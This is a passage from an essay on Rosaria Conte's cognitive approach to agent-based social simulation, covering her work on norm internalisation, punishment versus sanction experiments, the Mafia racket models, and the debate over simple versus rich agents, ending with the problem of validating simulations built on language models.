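
Conte, Andrighetto and Daniel Villatoro, a computer scientist in Barcelona, then asked why people follow some norms even when they expect no reward or punishment. In the basic theory, an agent might adopt a norm only to avoid a fine. Once an agent internalises a norm, it complies without weighing outside rewards or punishments, because the norm has given it a goal of its own. A shopper who began returning trolleys to get a deposit back might keep returning them at a shop that charges no deposit.

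An extended architecture, EMIL-I-A, allows for this. Its agents track how salient a norm is and can internalise it, after which they may comply automatically. They can also take back control, as Castelfranchi's driver does with an ambulance behind. This matters to the theory because a habit an agent could never interrupt would be no different from the hard-wired rules of the food model.

*Minding Norms* (2013), which Conte edited with Andrighetto and Campennì, describes the architecture most fully. Its main addition to the earlier papers is to treat recognition, adoption, compliance and internalisation as parts of one process, in which a norm's salience can change how an agent deals with it. The first simulation of internalisation was a proof of concept. To test whether people work this way, an experimenter would have to remove the rewards and punishments, see who still complied, and then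 distinguish internalised norms from habits.

### Punishment with and without a message

The laboratory came closest to testing its theory on people in its work on punishment. Economists usually treat punishment as a penalty that makes an offence less attractive. Giardini, Andrighetto and Conte argued in 2010 that people who punish often also tell the offender that the act broke a norm. They called a penalty alone "punishment" and a penalty with this message a "sanction". Andrighetto, Cranefield and colleagues (2013), in *(Social) Norms and Agent-Based Simulation*, explain that a sanction should work better because offenders and onlookers also learn from it that the norm exists.

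In *Punish and Voice* (2013), Andrighetto, Brandts, Conte, Sabater-Mir, Villatoro and colleagues tested this with 144 students at the University of Valencia. The students played a public goods game in fixed groups of four for 30 rounds. In each round, every player received 20 tokens and chose how many to put into a common pot. In the usual version, each token in the pot pays 0.4 to every member, so the group gains 1.6 in total but the contributor loses 0.6. The group therefore earns the most if everyone contributes, even though each player would earn more by keeping their own tokens.

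All groups played the first ten and last ten rounds in the same way. In the middle ten, the experimenters gave them different tools, with twelve groups in each treatment:

- **Punishment:** a player could pay one token to take three from another member, up to ten times per member per round.
- **Message:** a player could tell the others "One should contribute X", fill in the number and choose one of three reasons. These were that everyone would be better off, that it is what one should do, or that there would be consequences otherwise.
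- **Sanction:** a player could do both.

The average contributions, in tokens out of 20, were as follows.

| Treatment | Rounds 1–10 | Rounds 16–20 | Rounds 21–30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Punishment | 6.25 | 10.65 | 3.75 |
| Message | 8.33 | 9.90 | 5.05 |
| Sanction | 8.23 | 14.46 | 9.08 |

By rounds 16–20, groups with both tools (the sanction treatment) contributed 36 per cent more than those with punishment alone and 46 per cent more than those with messages alone. They also punished much less, assigning an average of 0.16 points per player per round, compared with 1.24 in the punishment treatment. Each point costs the punisher and the punished player four tokens between them, so punishment used up well under one token per player per round in the sanction treatment and about five in the punishment treatment. This is a large part of why earnings in rounds 11–20 were 31 per cent higher with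 sanctions than with punishment alone.

Messages worked quickly, but their effect faded. In rounds 11–15, groups with only messages did about as well as those with sanctions, and they fell behind only later. Andrighetto and colleagues conclude that the message establishes the norm and punishment keeps it salient.

The comparison with messages alone is more convincing, because those groups started level with the sanction groups. The punishment groups were already contributing about two tokens less than the sanction groups before they had any tools. That difference was not statistically significant, but it is about half the later gap of 3.8 tokens. With only twelve groups per treatment, chance could account for a good part of the later gap.

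It is also unclear how much of the effect comes from a norm. The message included an amount as well as an obligation, so it may have helped just by giving four strangers the same amount to aim for. In the sanction treatment, players relied most on the argument that everyone would be better off, which appeals more to shared interest than to duty. A treatment in which players could suggest an amount without saying that anyone ought to follow it would have separated the two explanations. Earlier experiments also gave mixed results. Marco Janssen, Elinor Ostrom and colleagues found in 2010 that cooperation lasted longer after communication alone than after communication with punishment, though their players could talk far more freely.

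The team then simulated the same game with agents that had two drives. An individual drive pushed each agent towards the action that had earned the most so far, and a normative drive pushed it towards cooperation, with more force as the norm became more salient. Messages and other agents' behaviour changed how salient the norm was. The simulation reproduced the main patterns, including that messages alone worked early on but later became less effective, and that agents punished more often when they could not send messages.

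The simulation reproduced the patterns in the students' behaviour but not the amounts they contributed, because its agents could only contribute a fixed sum or nothing. The patterns also diverged in the last ten rounds, when cooperation fell faster among the agents than among the students. Andrighetto and colleagues suggest that people may try to resist a decline they see coming, and the model does not include this kind of foresight. The experiment therefore supports the idea that punishment works better with a message, but it does not show that these two drives produce the effect in people.

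### The Sicilian Mafia

Protection rackets were harder to model. A shopkeeper who gets a demand for money may know that the law is against it and also that everyone else on the street pays. These two norms conflict, and the threat of violence adds a reason to pay that has nothing to do with norms.

Nardin, Andrighetto and colleagues (2014), including Conte and Paolucci, first modelled how the Mafia established itself in Southern Italy. *Simulating protection rackets* (Nardin, Andrighetto and colleagues, 2016) then presented the Palermo Scenario, a model of how legal and social norms affect rackets, with the Sicilian Mafia as its case study. The model applied the idea of immergence, previously explored on abstract grids, to a problem on which governments have to choose a policy.

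A model of this kind can help researchers compare policies, such as more policing and a campaign to persuade businesses not to pay, and explain why one might depend on the other. Its forecasts are harder to check because businesses that pay have good reason to hide it. Researchers rarely know how many pay, or whether they do so out of fear or because they think it is expected of them. Even if the model fits the history of one region, the same policy might not work against a different racket.

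## Her case for richer agents in social simulation

Few social simulations used agents as elaborate as those in the Palermo Scenario. Most modellers gave each agent a handful of rules, much as Schelling had done with his households. Conte thought the field was wasting its best opportunity by keeping its agents so simple, and she argued this repeatedly in print from the late 1990s until her death.

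Conte first made the case to engineers. In *Artificial social intelligence* (1999), she argued that many problems in building software agents called for better social capacities, by which she meant whatever lets an agent adapt to a world with other agents in it. Her two-page comment, *Agent-Based Modeling for understanding social intelligence* (2002), appeared in the proceedings of a colloquium on agent-based modelling that the US National Academy of Sciences held in October 2001. The main rival approach relied on theories of rationality, which usually take people's preferences as given and work out their best choice. Conte thought agent-based modelling was a better basis for a general theory of intelligence, because socially intelligent agents also learn, make and use artefacts, and manipulate symbols. Symbols mattered to her because, in her theory, an agent has to represent a norm before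 it can obey it.

### Who answers for harm

We can ask who is responsible when something goes wrong if agents can foresee consequences and choose between actions, but the question does not arise for Schelling's households. Conte and Paolucci (2004), in *Responsibility for Societies of Agents*, based responsibility on power. An agent is responsible for a harm it could have prevented or reduced, even if it neither caused nor intended the harm. Passengers who watch an assault and do nothing therefore share responsibility for it. A small child who hurts someone is not responsible, but the parent is. Guilt is narrower, since a guilty agent must also have caused the harm.

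Each of those passengers could have acted alone, so each has a share of the responsibility, and that share shrinks as the number of passengers grows. By contrast, if two colleagues jointly promise to send a fax and neither does, the person who asked can hold the pair to account. The pair then decides who bears the consequences, and outsiders may never learn whose fault it was.

Conte and Paolucci suggested that an artificial agent might be in the child's position, so that only its designer or user answers for what it does to others. Later in the same article they proposed holding automated systems themselves responsible, so that the systems' own reputations would suffer. The first arrangement looks more workable because, by their own account, answering for a harm can include repairing it, and a program usually has no resources of its own to pay for repairs.

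### Many rules, one pattern

Conte's fullest criticism of her field came in the 2014 article with Paolucci. It starts from the problem that different rules can produce the same social pattern. Conte and Paolucci list published models in which cooperation arises from copying a partner's last move, punishing cheats, reputation, or competition between groups. In other models, norms arise from punishment or habit. As with Schelling's board, reproducing a pattern in a simulation does not show that real people follow the same rules.

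They did not consider this a flaw in simulation, because real societies have the same property. A crowd may conform because its members imitate one another or because they all obey a norm. They objected to how modellers chose among the possible rules. Modellers usually started from the pattern, worked backwards to rules that would generate it, and kept the smallest set that did. Rules chosen this way have no source except the result the modeller wanted. One modeller may derive social control from ostracism and another from gossip, but if their agents have nothing in common, neither can use the other's work.

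Modellers call the preference for small rule sets KISS, for "keep it simple, stupid", and Conte and Paolucci credit the political scientist Robert Axelrod with introducing it. To see how common it was, they reviewed the 49 papers in the 2013 volume of JASSS. They classed 38 as simulations and judged that 30 of those followed KISS. They describe this as about 80 per cent of published papers, but it is 79 per cent of the simulations and 61 per cent of all the papers. The count covers one year, and they do not explain how they decided which models were simple. It is decent evidence that simple models dominated the journal, but it does not show whether those models were worse.

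They suspected that this was partly for professional reasons, because a minimal model is a convenient size for a paper in a small field with few outlets and a need for recognition. They also thought the habit was self-defeating. If a modeller invents the agents' rules to fit a result, a researcher who only wants forecasts may as well drop the agents and look for regularities in large datasets.

### The hawk

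Conte and Paolucci used the example of a hawk to explain what such models leave out. A hawk approaches its prey along a logarithmic spiral, r = a·e^(−bθ), where r is its distance from the prey, θ is the angle it has travelled around the prey, and a and b are constants. The angle ψ between the hawk's path and its line of sight to the prey satisfies tan ψ = 1/b, so the hawk can keep the prey at a constant angle of view throughout its approach.

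The equation describes the flight very well, but hawks don't fly by understanding spirals. Natural selection explains why hawks that flew this way had more offspring, but not what happens inside the bird to make it fly this way. A programmer could simply write the spiral into a simulated hawk as a rule, and Conte and Paolucci concede that this may be enough for an animal with fixed behaviour.

The spiral rule stops being enough when something changes, such as when the prey develops a way to escape the spiral. Whether the hawk can adapt depends on how much of its approach it learned and how much is fixed, for example by the position of its eyes, and the rule doesn't include that information. Conte and Paolucci therefore called an explanation fully generative only if it included the internal mechanisms that produce the behaviour.

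### Changing what people do

People produce societies, which keep changing them in turn. Conte and Paolucci found many models of how individuals give rise to segregation, norms or institutions, but very few of how these then act on individuals. Conte's project had called this second process immergence. A government that wants people to stop smoking or eat better needs to know about it. Search data can reveal people's habits, but Conte and Paolucci thought it would not yield an effective plan for changing them.

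Their best example is a popular leader who suddenly loses support. Supporters may notice others turning away, become less sure of their own opinion and drop it. Another possible explanation is cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding on to a belief against the evidence. In that case, supporters at first ignore bad news about the leader because changing their minds would be difficult. As the gap between them and everyone else widens, some hide their opinion, find the pretence hard to keep up, and eventually adopt the majority view.

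Support collapses abruptly in both cases, so a statistical model might predict the date equally well without identifying the cause. But a campaign to strengthen supporters' confidence would steady opinion only if doubt was the cause. This is a good reason to find out which process is at work, but a weaker reason to build elaborate agents, since a richer model of the mind can still be wrong. Some interventions also don't need to wait for a theory. For example, a randomised trial can show that a reminder letter raises tax payments before anyone knows why.

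### One programme instead of three camps

By the time the article appeared, the broader label "computational social science" was displacing "agent-based modelling". Conte and Paolucci distinguished three variants of it. In the deductive variant, researchers state general assumptions about individuals, often that they are rational, and derive what a society of them would do. This gave the field general theories, but their predictions were often poor. The generative variant is agent-based modelling, which they thought had produced no better predictions, partly because its models were so hard to validate. The complex variant uses methods from physics and data mining to find regularities in very large datasets.

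They accepted that the complex variant could predict well, especially where people's behaviour makes no difference. Their example was an epidemic, in which they thought a modeller could treat people like particles. This was a poor choice, because in the COVID-19 pandemic people stayed at home or went out partly according to what they believed about the disease, which affected how it spread.

Conte and Paolucci wanted the three camps to work on the same phenomenon, because they expected separate work to produce "tight but essentially useless theories" alongside accurate predictions that nobody understood. In the example of the falling leader, data analysts would trace the loss of support and complexity researchers would look for the tipping point. Cognitive scientists would then propose why people switch, agent-based modellers would check whether agents who switch for those reasons could produce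 the collapse, and experimenters would test the proposal on real people. The results would go back into the statistical models. Conte and Paolucci admitted that this would require different incentives in publishing and careers.

Their evidence that agent-based modelling was in decline consisted mostly of position papers, book titles and the name of a new American association. Conte later looked for quantitative evidence with Paolucci and Cecconi. In *Trends in social science* (2016), they compared citation growth across disciplines and found that simulation had unexpectedly helped some traditionally less productive ones to take off.

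### The manifesto and FuturICT

Conte had already taken part of this programme to a wider audience. In *Manifesto of computational social science*, Conte, Gilbert and colleagues (2012) welcomed the new data from phone calls, purchases and social networks, and wanted models that both predict and explain. The fourteen authors came from several disciplines, but the gaps they listed closely match Conte's research. For instance, evolutionary models had shown that groups benefit when some members punish free-riders, but had left out the mental mechanisms that lead anyone to punish. They also thought that the field had paid too little attention to how social patterns affect individuals and had yet to explain why people comply with norms. They acknowledged that modellers often validated their simulations only qualitatively.

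The manifesto was one of a set of papers setting out the vision of the FuturICT proposal. Conte was the third of five authors on the project's overview, Helbing, Bishop and colleagues' *FuturICT* (2012). According to the FuturICT proposal summary (2012), a "Planetary Nervous System" would collect data from phones, sensors and social media, and a "Living Earth Simulator" would use this data to explore the possible consequences of a decision. A public platform would open the data and models to everyone. The project had about 2,000 supporters and offers of more than €90 million in matching support.

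FuturICT reached the last six in a European competition for very large research projects. On 28 January 2013 the European Commission chose two other projects, on graphene and the human brain, to receive a billion euros each over ten years, according to CORDIS's *Flagships of science*. Conte and Paolucci later called FuturICT "unsuccessful but groundbreaking".

The project was in some tension with her case for richer agents. A simulator on that scale needs enormous numbers of agents, and Conte and Paolucci recognised a trade-off between how many agents a model has and how complex each can be. She was working on the simulator and the case for richer agents at the same time. *Towards a living earth simulator* (2013), by Paolucci, Conte and others, cites a 2011 working-paper version of the article on agents.

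### The defence of simple models

Axelrod wanted models to be simple so that a modeller who gets a surprising result can find out where it came from. Testing five values of each parameter takes 125 combinations with three parameters and almost ten million with ten, and each combination may need many runs if the model involves chance. A modeller with ten parameters can also adjust them until almost any pattern appears.

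Joshua Epstein defended simple rules as a form of explanation. According to Chen (2026) in *Complexity in the humanities and the humanities in complexity*, Epstein held that rules for individuals explain a social pattern if they can generate it in a simulation. Where several sets of rules can generate the same pattern, he proposed using laboratory findings about behaviour to choose between them. This partly answers the charge that the rules are arbitrary, if modellers actually use such findings.

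Epstein's later work moved closer to Conte's position in one respect. In *Inverse Generative Social Science*, Epstein proposed starting from a known pattern and evolving rules that could produce it. One aim was to find formal alternatives to the rational actor, possibly beginning with Agent_Zero, an agent Epstein had designed with emotions as well as reason. Conte would have had less reason to object to the agent than to the procedure, because she and Paolucci had criticised working backwards from the pattern.

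Conte and Paolucci acknowledged that the cognitive models they favored were hard to calibrate, that is, to match to a real system by setting their parameters, and that the necessary data took longer to collect. They granted that this made the usefulness of complex agents for simulating real systems questionable. In March 2013, a Google Scholar search for social simulations with one such type, "BDI" agents, which reason from beliefs, desires and intentions, returned about 7,060 results. But this work mostly attracted computer scientists and seldom appeared in the main social science journals.

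They also did not address a further difficulty. Agents with different beliefs and goals can behave in the same way, just as different individual behaviours can produce the same social pattern. Giving agents beliefs and goals therefore increases the number of models that fit, unless researchers can also observe some of the intermediate steps. The Valencia experiment on punishment was a start, because it varied messages and fines separately. Without such experiments, the simpler model is usually better because its failures are easier to diagnose. Conte's case is much stronger where someone wants to change behaviour and can run experiments on the people concerned.

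### The dispute in 2025 and 2026

Social simulators still disagree about how much should go into an agent. In the ESSA presidents' October 2025 history of the field, Verhagen and colleagues said the variety among themselves reflected the "multitude of positions" in the community. In February 2026, Chen argued for richer agents. In Chen's view, even the most advanced simulations fall far short of human psychology, and novelists have long represented people better. In July 2026, *Bounded personality diversity boosts collective intelligence* drew attention to the opposite tradition, of simple agents. The standard example of that tradition is "boids", simulated birds that flock realistically by avoiding collisions, matching their neighbours' direction and steering towards the centre of the group. The paper raises the possibility that some of human culture also comes from simple rules.

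Large language models have changed the argument for richer agents, because they make agents that talk, remember and plan much easier to build. The programmers of EMIL-A had to design each step an agent took to recognise a norm. A modeller can now give a language model a description of a person, some memory and a way to make plans, and place it among other agents. Researchers first demonstrated this in 2023, in a virtual town resembling the game *The Sims*, and many similar simulations followed.

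Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation*, reviewed this work and concluded that language models may make the old problem of validation worse. The agents seem lifelike, but they can exaggerate stereotypes of the groups they are meant to represent, and the same input can produce different outputs. The models were also trained on scientific literature, so if a population of agents segregates, the cause may be their interaction or the model may have absorbed Schelling's result. For validation, many of the studies relied on whether the behaviour looked plausible, or on outcomes only loosely connected to the mechanisms supposed to produce them.

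Language-model agents are also complex in a different way from EMIL-A agents. A modeller can look up which normative belief led an EMIL-A agent to comply, but Larooij and Törnberg consider it virtually impossible to determine why a language model gave a particular output. A simulation can therefore have much more realistic agents without explaining what they do. Larooij and Törnberg do not consider validation impossible, but they expect the scientific value of these simulations to depend on it.
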